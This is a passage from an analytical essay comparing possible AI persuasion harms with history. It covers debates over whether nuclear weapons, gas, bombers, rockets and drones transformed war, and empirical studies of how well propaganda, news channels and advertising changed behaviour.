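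Speed also changes who makes the decisions. An army that kills with bayonets needs many people to keep obeying orders. A nuclear war might be over in the time one man can stay awake, and a few leaders, or plans already stored in their computers, would decide most of it. Schelling pointed out that earlier wars had usually stayed limited because they ended when the losing side surrendered, before the winner had done its worst. The threat of worse to come was part of the bargaining. If the worst can happen in the first few hours, the two sides have to agree on restraint, or at least practise it, while still fighting.

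Schelling also described a change in the order of events. In the past, an army normally had to beat the enemy's army before it could do terrible things to the enemy's people. The Germans could not reach most French civilians in the First World War without first breaking the Allied lines, and by then they would have been close to winning. Aircraft and rockets could pass over the armies, but with ordinary explosives they could not do enough damage to settle a war between roughly equal powers. Germany's V-2 rocket reached London, but in Schelling's view it needed a nuclear warhead to be worth launching. With nuclear weapons, a country can devastate an enemy whose forces are intact, even if it is losing the war.

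Nuclear weapons let great powers do to each other what they could already do to weaker opponents. Schelling's examples of the earlier practice include British aircraft bombing Arabian tribesmen in the 1920s and 1930s, and General Sheridan attacking the Cheyennes in their winter camps. He also observed that "opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not". An army that meets an equal army may achieve nothing, but if two countries burn each other's cities, neither has protected its own people. The ability to retaliate protects them only if it deters the first attack.

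Nuclear weapons gave violence a larger role as a means of bargaining. Threats to hurt civilians are ancient, but in the past they mostly came after a victory. Nuclear threats could take the place of victory, and they worked best if nobody carried them out. Schelling also saw the atomic attacks on Japan as bargaining, aimed less at the factories of Hiroshima than at the survivors in Tokyo, who had to decide whether to surrender.

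Schelling then added that nuclear weapons may make this difference and "also may not". If each side's weapons are easy to destroy on the ground, the side that shoots first may escape punishment, like the faster of two gunfighters, and the weapons encourage war. If they are well protected, neither side has to hurry. He asked readers to imagine that countries could drop only one bomb a day. The explosions would be just as large, but the war would resemble a vast campaign of terrorism, with time between the blows to think and negotiate. The character of the war therefore depends not only on the size of the explosions but also on how many weapons there are, how well protected they are and how fast they can arrive.

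### Blackett's case for continuity

The best-known contemporary argument that the atomic bomb was not a new kind of weapon came from Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who had worked on military operations during the war and won the Nobel Prize in 1948. He made it that year in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*, published in America as *Fear, War, and the Bomb*. The United States had proposed international control of atomic energy, with free inspection, and the Soviet Union had refused. *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), the Spectator's review of the book, explains that the argument mattered to Blackett because it made this refusal easier to defend: if atomic bombs were "not an altogether different order of weapon", they did not need such drastic political treatment.

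Blackett argued from the bombing of Germany, which offered a much larger sample than two Japanese cities. The Allies dropped 1.3 million tons of ordinary bombs on Germany, yet German war production went on rising until the summer of 1944. He concluded that Germany lost the war mainly through its enormous losses in the land battles, above all in the east. He assumed that about 400 improved atomic bombs would do the same material damage:

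1,300,000 tons ÷ 400 bombs = 3,250 tons of ordinary bombs per atomic bomb

The Soviet Union was much larger than Germany and had more people, so he thought a decisive attack on it would take thousands of bombs. Others drew similar conclusions from the Survey, including Hessler, a former naval officer, in *The A-Bomb Won't Do What You Think!*, an article for the American magazine Collier's.

The details of Hiroshima give this view some support. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that the large factories on the edge of the city, which accounted for 74 per cent of its industrial production, were almost completely undamaged and could have returned to nearly normal output within 30 days. Trains were running through the city two days after the explosion. According to a later essay from the Hoover Institution, Brodie and his colleagues built a permanent theory of war on two small,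 flimsy cities that had taken no precautions, and a 20,000-ton bomb may do little to a hardened target.

Brodie had in effect answered Blackett two years earlier. He assumed the same kind of destruction that Germany had suffered in the last year of the war, "only telescoped in time" and considerably multiplied. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's former scientific adviser, made the same objection in the Daily Telegraph. According to a newspaper report of the time, *The Atomic Bomb in War*, he accused Blackett of brushing aside the immense difference between bombing spread over years and destruction everywhere at once. He added that two thirds of the Allied bombs fell in the final year of the war, which Blackett's graphs left out, and that bombs exploding at ground level could make a site too radioactive to repair for months.

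Blackett's arithmetic is open to this objection because it doesn't account for time. His 400 atomic bombs may do as much damage as 1.3 million tons of conventional bombs, but a country that loses everything in a week cannot repair, disperse or replace what it had, the way Germany did for years.

In *Letter on Blackett's Book* (1949), Volta Torrey, a journalist who had helped write the Survey, attacked Blackett's use of it, pointing out that the Survey itself had judged Allied air power decisive. Ten plants made 80 per cent of Germany's aviation fuel. After the Allies began bombing such plants in May 1944, the German air force's monthly fuel consumption fell from 195,000 tons to 41,000 by November. Torrey wrote that an elephant is much bigger than a mouse but also has only one brain and one heart, so the number of bombs need not grow with the size of the country. This is a good reply to the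 estimate of thousands of bombs, but it does little to show that the atomic bomb was new, because ordinary bombs can also cripple an economy if hitting a few well-chosen targets is enough.

Other critics partly agreed with Blackett. The Spectator's reviewer accepted that a few bombs would not defeat a major power that was still in good order. But he doubted that the Allies would have dared to land in Normandy if they had known that Germany had even two or three, because the landing depended on one small area for its supplies. He also blamed much of the confusion on the word "decisive". Probably no weapon has ever been decisive in the sense that it could conquer an equal country without any other forces, but the atomic bomb had a better claim than any other weapon to be decisive in the sense of tipping the balance between equals.

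The physicist Philip Morrison had written a frightening description of what one atomic bomb would do to New York. Morrison (1949), in *Blackett's Analysis of the Issues*, still held that there was no defence against such bombs, but he accepted that even a thousand of them would not by themselves decide a major war. He explained that he and his colleagues had been writing about homes and human misery, whereas Blackett was writing about production and territory. Fowler (1949), in *P.M.S. Blackett*, found Blackett's book thoughtful but was convinced that atomic bombing would be far more effective than the bombing of the Second World War.

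Much of the quarrel therefore came from people measuring different things. Blackett asked how many bombs it would take to win a war, and he may have been closer to the right answer than his critics allowed. But a country could eventually build that many bombs, and his own estimate implied that one with several thousand could do something no air force had done before.

### Did the change come in 1945?

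Energy per kilogram jumped in a single day, with the first nuclear test in July 1945, but most of what Brodie and Schelling described took longer. AI Impacts cites a count of nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests, five of which had been exploded, leaving four. Those four could do dreadful harm, but Blackett thought it would take about 400 to equal the bombing of Germany.

The United States also defeated Japan's forces before it hurt Japan. American troops had to capture the Mariana Islands before B-29s could operate from there, and by August 1945 Japan had lost most of its merchant fleet and could hardly defend its skies. Brodie wrote in 1946 that only aircraft could bomb anything more than 200 miles away, and that rockets with a range of thousands of miles were still well in the future. He was reasoning about a future war in which both sides knew how to make atomic bombs and the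 attack would open with hundreds of them or, more likely, thousands. He expected both sides to have that knowledge within five to ten years.

Nuclear arsenals developed in stages. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, which made nuclear retaliation possible. In 1952, the United States tested a full-scale thermonuclear device, which draws much of its energy from fusing light atoms. Intercontinental missiles followed at the end of the 1950s, and by the mid-1960s the United States had more than 30,000 nuclear weapons.

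Building more bombs probably mattered more than building bigger ones. The most powerful bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba, had a yield of 50 million tons, 2,500 times that of Fat Man, but by the cube-root rule it would wreck only about 184 times the area. A bigger bomb also adds little against a city that one small bomb can destroy. How many bombs a country could build depended on their cost. Schelling described a new situation in which advanced countries could afford warheads in large quantities. Low cost therefore contributed to the change, although it was not what made the first bombs remarkable.

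Although the physics had a sharp threshold, the political change was gradual. In 1948 an informed person could reasonably deny that existing bombs had transformed war. By the mid-1960s that was much harder to deny, although no single weapon introduced in between accounted for the whole change.

### The features that made the difference

All of the following changes required greater explosive power, but each also required something else, such as enough bombs or a means of delivering them.

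- The harm became fast enough to outrun repair, mobilisation, negotiation and second thoughts.
- A few people could do what had once required the continued effort of very many.
- A defence that stopped most of the attack could still fail, because each weapon that got through did so much damage.
- A country could devastate an equal opponent without first defeating the forces that protected it.
- Retaliation could deter an attack but could not undo the harm, since one side's losses did not reduce the other's.

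## Which other weapons were expected to transform war, and did they?

The atomic bomb is the best-known weapon that changed war, so anyone who compares a new technology with it has chosen a known success rather than a typical new weapon. Between the 1890s and 1945, well-informed people also expected rapid-fire guns, poison gas, bombers and rockets to transform war, and most of them were at least half wrong.

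### Rapid-fire guns

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, studied the future of war for eight years and concluded in the late 1890s that great powers could no longer fight one another to a decisive result. He began his argument with the rifle. A soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and lighter ammunition let a Russian soldier carry 170 cartridges, up from 84 in 1877. The new bullets also flew almost flat and could hit anyone along a thousand yards or more of their path, while the old ones flew in a high arc and endangered only people near where they landed.

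Bloch expected a short period of appalling slaughter, after which no general could get his troops to press an attack. According to *The Great War* (2016), he thought defenders with barbed wire, machine guns and rapid-fire cannon would always have the advantage. Everybody would be in trenches, and the armies would face each other until famine and bankruptcy broke up the societies behind them.

Much of this happened. The Western Front barely moved for most of the First World War. But generals went on ordering attacks for years, and most soldiers obeyed. Bloch had also thought that the five main continental powers could not afford £4 million a day for their armies, but they found the money. *Science and the Great War*, written during the fighting, concluded that he had greatly exaggerated the danger of swift ruin but had seen a great deal that military experts had missed. The Russian, German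 and Austro-Hungarian monarchies fell after it was written, in 1917 and 1918, so Bloch was more accurate about ruin than about how soon it would come.

The guns changed battle in kind, because men could no longer cross open ground through courage and numbers. But they did not make a great war impossible or unwinnable, because states could borrow, ration food and reorganise their workforce far more than he had expected. In *The Next War* (1921), the American journalist Will Irwin put the number of women in direct war work in Britain and its colonies at three million.

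### Poison gas

Armies turned to gas partly to break the deadlock that Bloch had foreseen. According to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, they used it in almost every large battle but never broke the deadlock with it. The first big German attack, at Ypres in April 1915, opened a gap in the Allied line. In *Callinicus*, a defence of chemical warfare, the biochemist Haldane (1925) explained that the Germans did not exploit the gap because they had few reserves nearby and their respirators were too poor to let them follow the cloud closely. Respirators then improved on both sides, and Germany gave up cloud attacks in 1916. According to *Trauma-toxicology*, chemical weapons caused about 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million other casualties in the war.

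The forecasts grew more frightening after the war. Irwin quoted an expert who said that a dozen large bombs of Lewisite, a new American gas, might have wiped out the population of Berlin if the wind had been right. Irwin thought the expert was probably not exaggerating much.

Haldane found a misplaced decimal point in a similar calculation for London. Somebody had used a cube of gas ten metres across instead of one, which made the volume 1,000 times too large and implied that ten aeroplanes could do what would take ten thousand. He preferred to start from a real bombardment, in March 1918, when the Germans fired 150,000 mustard-gas shells into about 20 square miles near Cambrai, an area the size of central London. The shells caused 4,500 casualties and 50 deaths, or one death for every 3,000 shells. Haldane estimated that the same number of high-explosive shells would have killed tens of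 thousands of Londoners.

Gas therefore increased suffering without changing what armies could achieve, mainly because masks were cheap and worked well once soldiers expected an attack. Civilians without masks also had some protection, because they could leave the area or shelter in an upstairs room, which was nearly gas-proof with the windows shut and no fire burning.

### The bomber

The Italian general Giulio Douhet thought that bombers could defeat an unprepared country in a few days. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), he imagined a force of 50 bombing units, each able to destroy a circle 500 metres across in a single flight:

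area destroyed per day = 50 × π × (250 m)² ≈ 9.8 square kilometres ≈ 3.8 square miles

The American fire raids of March 1945 came close to this rate, though the match is not exact because Douhet's bombers would have dropped gas as well. He seems to have estimated the damage better than the response to it. In a passage reprinted in Air Force Magazine's *Apocalypse Then* (2013), he predicted that the people themselves would rise up and demand an end to the war, but Japan fought on for five months after the raids.

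He also argued that defence was hopeless. An attacker can send his whole force against any one of, say, 20 cities. A defender who does not know which one is next needs an equal force at each, and so needs 20 times as many aircraft. Baldwin (1932), a former prime minister, reached a similar conclusion in *A Fear for the Future*, a speech to the House of Commons, because aircraft were hard to find in many cubic miles of cloud. He said that "the bomber will always get through" and that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own.

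Both arguments depend on the defender being unable to see the bombers coming. By the end of the decade, radar gave enough warning for fighters to wait on the ground and then meet a raid together. Many bombers still got through, especially at night, but the attacker lost aircraft in the raids and had to keep repeating them.

The British government had meanwhile tried to quantify the danger. It had little evidence, since German raids had killed only 1,413 people in Britain during the First World War, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). From the raids of 1917 and 1918, the Air Staff estimated 50 casualties per ton of bombs. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history, reports that by 1937 most senior civil officials no longer knew where the figure came from. They kept multiplying it by ever larger estimates of German bomb tonnage.

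| | Expected before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in a fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in a year | 222,000 in the whole war |
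| Psychiatric cases | 3 to 4 million in six months | No mass breakdown |

At 50 casualties per ton, the forecast of 1.8 million dead and injured implies 36,000 tons of bombs in 60 days. Germany took more than five years to drop about twice that weight on the United Kingdom. *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of Titmuss's history, attributes the rest of the error to shelters and evacuation, a lack of research on high explosive and an exaggerated respect for German air power.

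The planners also worried about the wrong harm. They asked for 17,000 soldiers to control the panic they expected and issued a million burial forms, but did too little for people who had lost their homes. There were 35 such people for every person killed. The Spectator (1950), reviewing the history, noted that psychiatrists' consulting rooms were deserted and officials had to coax people into leaving the cities.

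Germany and Japan suffered far worse bombing than London. Military History Matters' *The Command of the Air by Giulio Douhet* says Douhet was wrong about London, but adds that bombing has killed millions since he wrote. Bombers greatly increased civilian deaths, but until they carried atomic bombs, they did not produce the war Douhet had forecast, in which a great power collapses within days.

### The V-2

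Baldwin's claim finally proved true of the V-2 rocket, which flew faster than sound and could not be stopped by any gun or fighter. Nazi propagandists called it a vengeance weapon and encouraged Germans to hope it would turn the war in their favor. From September 1944 to March 1945, the British authorities recorded 1,054 rockets landing in Britain, about five a day. The attack ended only when Allied troops reached the launch sites.

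Each rocket carried about a ton of explosive, so the whole seven-month campaign against Britain delivered slightly less than the 1,129 tons dropped in an average American raid on a Japanese city. This is why Schelling remarked that the V-2 lacked a payload worth carrying. The rocket's ability to get through defences was new in kind, but its effect on the war was small, and nobody studying the V-2 alone could have learned how important long-range missiles would become.

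### Lines that people agree to draw

Governments do not always put their strictest rules on the most destructive weapons. Mustard gas killed about one in 40 of the British soldiers it injured, and Haldane estimated that shells killed one in three, but diplomats outlawed only the gas. The great fire raid on Tokyo counts as conventional, although it was far more destructive than the tiny Davy Crockett, which counts as a nuclear weapon, would be.

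Schelling thought such lines hold because they are simple. In extracts from his *Arms and Influence* collected in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he points out that "no gas" leaves the two sides nothing to settle, whereas "some gas" requires them to settle how much, where and against whom, usually without being able to talk. Likewise, if ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, it is hard to say why eleven or a hundred are not. He accepted that a small nuclear bomb need not do more damage than the same yield of TNT, but everybody knows the difference and expects everybody else to treat it as a line.

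Such a line also gets stronger each time countries respect it. Schelling argued that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons later, it would have had good reason to use them in Korea, even without a military need, to keep them from seeming special.

Baldwin had been much more pessimistic. He told the Commons that war would break down all conventions, and cited gas, which Britain had condemned in 1915 and soon used itself. He was right about bombing. Munitions factories stood in towns, so military and civilian targets were hard to separate, and both sides gradually came to bomb civilians. But the armies fighting in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. Schelling thought the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned gas, only gave both sides a rule they could choose to keep, with retaliation as the penalty for breaking it.

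Simplicity is probably only part of the explanation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. Gas had also proved less useful than its advocates hoped, so armies gave up little by not using it. Even the threat of retaliation does not always deter. In a 1934 speech about bombing, which Schelling quotes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Churchill suggested that two powers equally able to hurt each other by some method of war would probably both avoid it. But by 1940 Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities.

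A limit on persuasion would face the same difficulty as the ban on bombing civilians. A ban on all persuasion would be simple but absurd, and whatever limit were set on its efficiency, people could ask why it shouldn't be a little higher.

### Cheap autonomous drones

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that small autonomous drones could be weapons of mass destruction even if each carried only enough explosive to kill one person. Killing 100,000 people with piloted drones would take an enormous organisation whose members kept agreeing to do it, because each drone needs a pilot. Schelling had this constraint in mind when he wrote about ice picks. Drones that choose their own targets would remove it, and a few people could launch as many as they could buy.

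Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former American soldier, replied in 2017 that militaries were already developing ways to jam, shoot down and trap small drones, and that even chicken wire could stop the smallest. He also doubted that governments would mass-produce them to slaughter civilians. A drone with a tiny charge has to reach its victim, and a closed window may stop it. However, wire protects buildings much better than people on their way to work, and a surprise attack would come before anyone had put it up.

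The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far. Both sides have built millions of small drones, which make it deadly to move in the open for miles behind the front and have driven soldiers underground, much as Bloch's rifles did. Crews hang nets over supply roads and jam the drones' radio links. Both sides have responded to the jamming with drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and with software that steers a drone over the last stretch after it loses the signal. In most cases a person still chooses the target. Drones have greatly changed the battlefield, but they have not enabled a handful of people to massacre a population.

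No treaty banning autonomous weapons was in force in 2026, although the United Nations Secretary-General had called for one by that year. Schelling's argument suggests that such a treaty is hard to write partly because autonomy comes in degrees and someone looking at the wreckage can't tell whether a person approved the strike.

### What a handful of cases can prove

Among the five older weapons, only the atomic bomb clearly did what its most serious forecasters expected, and even that took years. Bloch correctly predicted trench warfare but was wrong that war would be impossible. Gas, the conventional bomber and the V-2 fell well short of expectations. Forecasts that a weapon would be too terrible to use have been especially inaccurate. Rudyard Kipling hoped for a machine that would infallibly kill half the men in any battle, after which war would stop by itself. When people said the same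 about gas, the Evening Post's *War by Annihilation* (1921) answered that no destructive new weapon had ever kept a nation from rushing into war.

This record is a reason to ask for more than an alarming analogy, but one success in five is very weak evidence about the sixth case. Even if the five cases were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1 to about 70 per cent. The sample isn't random, because people remember the most dramatic forecasts. Nor are the cases independent, since the bomber and the rocket both became far more dangerous once they could carry the atomic bomb. Some warnings may also have failed because people acted on them. British planners overestimated deaths, but their fears led to evacuation and shelters, which kept the number down.

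Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. In the book where he corrected the arithmetic about gas, Haldane wrote that explosives might at best become about twice as destructive. He knew that the energy inside the atom could exceed this limit, but he expected people to be taking holidays on the moon before anyone harnessed it, and the first atomic bomb exploded 20 years after the book appeared.

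## How well did propaganda and advertising work before AI?

Judging whether AI persuasion is a new kind of harm requires knowing how strong earlier persuasion was, and estimates of that differ enormously. One economist attributes about a tenth of the participation in the Rwandan genocide to a single radio station. Two political scientists estimate that leaflets, phone calls and doorstep visits from American campaigns have, on average, no effect on how people vote in general elections. Both estimates come from careful work and could be right.

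### The persuasion rate

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, put studies of voters, shoppers, donors and investors on a single scale, the persuasion rate. This is the share of people exposed to a message who change their behaviour because of it, among those not already behaving that way. Researchers usually calculate it by comparing people whom a campaign targets with similar people whom it leaves alone:

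persuasion rate = difference in behaviour ÷ (difference in exposure × share still to be persuaded)

Before a congressional election in 1998, canvassers in New Haven called on randomly chosen households and urged people to vote. Turnout was 47.2 per cent among their targets and 44.8 per cent among everyone else, a difference of 2.4 points. But the canvassers managed to speak to only 27.9 per cent of their targets, and since 44.8 per cent would have voted anyway, only 55.2 per cent were left to persuade:

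0.024 ÷ (0.279 × 0.552) ≈ 0.156, or 15.6 per cent

So the canvassers brought out about one in six of the people they spoke to who would otherwise have stayed at home. The corrections can change the estimate a great deal. In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point has a persuasion rate of 50 per cent, because only a tenth of the targets receive the letter and 80 per cent of people would vote anyway.

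| Message | Behaviour | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder card, Chicago, 1924 | Registering to vote | 13.4% |
| Doorstep visit, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | 15.6% |
| One to three mailed cards, New Haven, 1998 | Voting | 1.0% |
| Independent television station, Russia, 1999 | Voting for anti-Putin parties | 7.7% |
| *New York Times* endorsement, 2000 | Supporting Al Gore | 2.0% |
| Free *Washington Post* subscription, Virginia, 2005 | Voting Democratic | 19.5% |
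| Five extra clothing catalogues, 2002 | Buying at least one item | 4.2–6.9% |
| Woman's photograph on a loan offer, South Africa, 2003 | Applying for the loan | 0.7% |

The photograph is the nearest thing in the table to manipulation, since it gave recipients no information about the loan. It raised the application rate from 8.5 to 9.1 per cent, as much as cutting the monthly interest rate from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent did. That is a valuable effect for a lender, but it means the photograph persuaded fewer than one recipient in a hundred to apply.

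In New Haven, the cards produced 0.6 extra voters for every 100 people on the mailing list, while the visits produced about 8.6 for every 100 people the canvassers spoke to, or 14 times as many. But visits took more labour than cards, and that limited the number of conversations any campaign could hold, at least until software could hold them too.

The rate is an imperfect measure because it describes the average effect of a message, not the effect of sending one more, and because it varies with the audience and the quality of the message. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula often overstates the causal rate. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) also distinguishes two rates that are easy to confuse. Suppose 1,000 people hear a broadcast, 600 of them would have voted for the party anyway, and the broadcast wins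 over 40 of the other 400. The "forward" rate, which measures how easily the broadcast persuades, is 40 out of 400, or 10 per cent. The "backward" rate, which measures how much of the party's vote the broadcast explains, is 40 out of 640, or about 6 per cent.

### Broadcasters that changed what people did

The figure for Rwanda is of this second sort. The killers in 1994 were Hutu extremists in the government, militias and many ordinary civilians, and most of their victims belonged to the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, set up by extremists the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages' RTLM reception with the number of villagers later prosecuted, about 510,000 in the whole country. Reception depended partly on which hills stood between a village and the transmitter, which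 should have nothing to do with how violent its people already were.

Villages with better reception had more perpetrators. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 of them, or 9.9 per cent of the total. The share was 6.5 per cent for individual violence and 29 per cent for the organised militias, which probably did most of the killing. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference, so the content of the broadcasts seems to have mattered, not just having a radio.

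Most of the effect on the militias was indirect. About 6,000 people joined because their own village could hear the station, and another 16,000 because villages within ten kilometres could. Militiamen who had heard the broadcasts apparently went from hill to hill and recruited others. If this recruitment spread like the chain of rumours described earlier, each recruit brought in about 0.73 more on average. That is below the tipping point, but enough to make the total almost four times the direct effect.

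These numbers are uncertain, partly because a household that could receive RTLM may have owned no radio or left it off. The calculation also assumes that nobody would have found another way to spread the message if RTLM had gone silent. Scott Straus, who interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, reported that most denied that radio was their main reason for joining. He argued that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence, which would mean that the same broadcasts might have had no effect in a country at peace. Good Authority, a political science site, noted that Yanagizawa-Drott's kind of estimate cannot disprove Straus's argument.

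Germany is a more complicated case because its radio stations went from mostly excluding the Nazis to campaigning for them. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and four colleagues compared districts with stronger and weaker signals. Until 1933 the government controlled the radio and kept the Nazis mostly off it, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations campaigned for him in the five weeks before the March election, and the effect reversed. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But in places with little history of anti-Semitism, the broadcasts made people less receptive to the Nazi message.

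The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932, even though radio, the most modern medium in the country, was being used against the party.

Fox News, a conservative American channel, began in October 1996 and had to negotiate with each local cable company, so neighbouring towns got it in different years for reasons unrelated to their politics. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared 9,256 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in those that had the channel by the 2000 presidential election. That implies about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election that George W. Bush won by 537 votes in Florida. The estimated share of non-Republican viewers whom Fox News convinced to vote Republican depends on who counts as a viewer. It is 3 to 8 per cent if viewers include everyone who recalled watching in the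 past week, and 11 to 28 per cent if they include only people who recorded at least half an hour of the channel in a viewing diary.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40 per cent of the places the earlier study had counted as lacking Fox News had it. With better data, the gain fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. They also used channel numbers to estimate the effect, since people watch a channel more when its number is low. Watching Fox News for an extra two and a half minutes a week raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the viewers affected. From this they built a model in which people choose news they agree with and then move further in its direction. In the model, removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, as the channel's audience and slant grew. The 2008 figure is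 huge for one channel, but it can't be checked directly and is extrapolated a long way from the effect of a few minutes of viewing.

News outlets don't always move voters toward their owners' politics. As Martin and Yurukoglu note, both of the free newspapers in the Virginia experiment raised the Democratic vote, even though one was the conservative *Washington Times*.

### Campaigns and advertisements that changed very little

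Field experiments on election campaigns have mostly found much smaller effects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analyzed 40 earlier experiments and nine of their own, in which canvassers talked with voters at their doors. The average effect on candidate choice was zero in both the earlier experiments and the new ones. They had less evidence on television and online advertising, but their best estimate for those was also zero.

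Kalla and Broockman think the visits in their experiments didn't work because, by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have heard the arguments they care about and know which party each candidate belongs to. A visitor can tell them little that would make them switch. For these experiments, they reject the common explanation that rival campaigns cancel each other out. A rival who doesn't know which voters received a visit can't reply to those voters alone, so if the visits had worked, the people visited should have voted differently from the rest.

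There were exceptions. Contact months before an election often changed people's stated preferences, but the effect faded before they voted. Campaigns also had some success in primaries and ballot measures, where no party label helps people decide. One organisation ran experiments early in the year to find which voters were responsive, then concentrated on them. In the presidential race in one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. That gain is substantial, but finding it took a large organisation with unusual expertise.

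Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. In 59 experiments with 34,000 participants, they showed some people a campaign advertisement and others an unrelated one. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, and voting intentions by less than one percentage point. Attack and promotional advertisements, early and late ones, and those from either party all had similarly small effects, though the researchers had suspected that small averages might hide large effects on particular people.

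In an experiment outside the survey setting, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured votes in precincts where online advertisements had appeared more than 1.1 million times in total, and found a similarly small effect. "There are no game-changers," Vavreck told The New Republic, which also reported that television advertising has larger, though still small, effects in less prominent races such as those for the House. Even a gain of half a point can decide a close election, so it makes sense for campaigns to keep paying for advertisements.

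Companies have not done much better, even though they can count their sales. In the early 1960s the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising from market to market. Sales rose both where it spent more and where it spent less, so it cut its budget in most places. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also describe an experiment with more than a million and a half Yahoo! users, in which online advertising raised purchases at a large retailer by 3 per cent. Even with that many people, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

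In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021), Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman examined 288 brands of everyday goods. They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of television market borders, where similar shoppers see different numbers of advertisements. For the median brand, 10 per cent more advertising raised sales by about 0.14 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the brands were losing money on the last advertisements they bought.

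The Russian accounts that alarmed the Consilience Project also seem much less persuasive when researchers study the people who saw their posts. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts those users could have seen in 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and most were strong Republicans, who needed little persuading. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could see about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes, so posts may be shared hundreds of millions of times and still persuade very few people. However, they could not randomise exposure, they studied only Twitter, and their method would miss any influence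 of the stolen emails, which reached the public mainly through the press.

### Why the results differ

How well propaganda worked depended partly on whether people had other sources of news. Few rural Rwandans read newspapers, and for most people radio was the only source of news. Yanagizawa-Drott found weaker effects in villages where more of the Hutu population had been to school, perhaps because they could read the independent press. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had less effect in towns with more cable channels. But it still had some effect in 2000, when CNN had twice as many viewers, so competition reduces a broadcaster's influence without necessarily removing it.

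Length of exposure matters too. People in the Fox News towns could have watched the channel for years, whereas an advertisement lasts 30 seconds and its effect may disappear within days. The difference also comes partly from what the studies measure. A study of Fox News measures the effect of a whole channel arriving, while an experiment on leaflets measures the effect of one more message on a voter who has already seen hundreds. Even if that last leaflet has no effect, a party that stopped campaigning altogether might still lose votes.

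People are also easier to persuade when they have no firm opinion. One extra television commercial a week for a new yogurt affected households that had never tried it as much as a 10-cent price cut did. On households that had already bought it, the effect was a fifth as large and might have been zero. Shoppers had known most of the 288 brands for years, and most American voters have long known which party they prefer.

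Evidence from German radio seems to contradict this, because anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism was already strong. The two findings are consistent if firm opinions make people resist only the messages that oppose those opinions. A broadcast may convince someone who already hates his neighbours that he can now act on that hatred.

RTLM let listeners know, truthfully, that the new government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property. So some of its effect came from announcing what armed men in power wanted and would allow, which a foreign troll farm or an advertiser cannot do. Getting people to act on a view they already hold is also generally easier than changing the view. Doorstep visits in New Haven got one in six non-voters to vote, but similar visits changed almost nobody's choice of candidate.

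### Earlier claims of irresistible persuasion

Long before these measurements existed, people repeatedly claimed that persuasion had become irresistible, and many of them stood to gain from saying so.

After the First World War, the German general Erich Ludendorff wrote that enemy propaganda had hypnotised his country as a snake hypnotises a rabbit. He had a reason to blame propaganda, since his army had just lost. Bernays argued in *Propaganda* (1928) that its wartime success had shown how to organise the public mind in peacetime. He also had an interest in the claim, because he sold that service for a living. His most famous stunt was to have women smoke in New York's 1929 Easter parade, but women had been taking up smoking for years before then.

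Evidence from the next two decades pointed to much weaker effects. Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz (1948) studied German soldiers in the Second World War and concluded that Allied leaflets did little as long as a soldier's own small unit held together. Researchers who followed American voters through presidential campaigns in the 1940s found that most became surer of the opinions they already held. By 1960 most scholars believed that mass communication had "minimal effects". That was an overcorrection, because surveys of the time could not have detected an effect the size of Fox News's.

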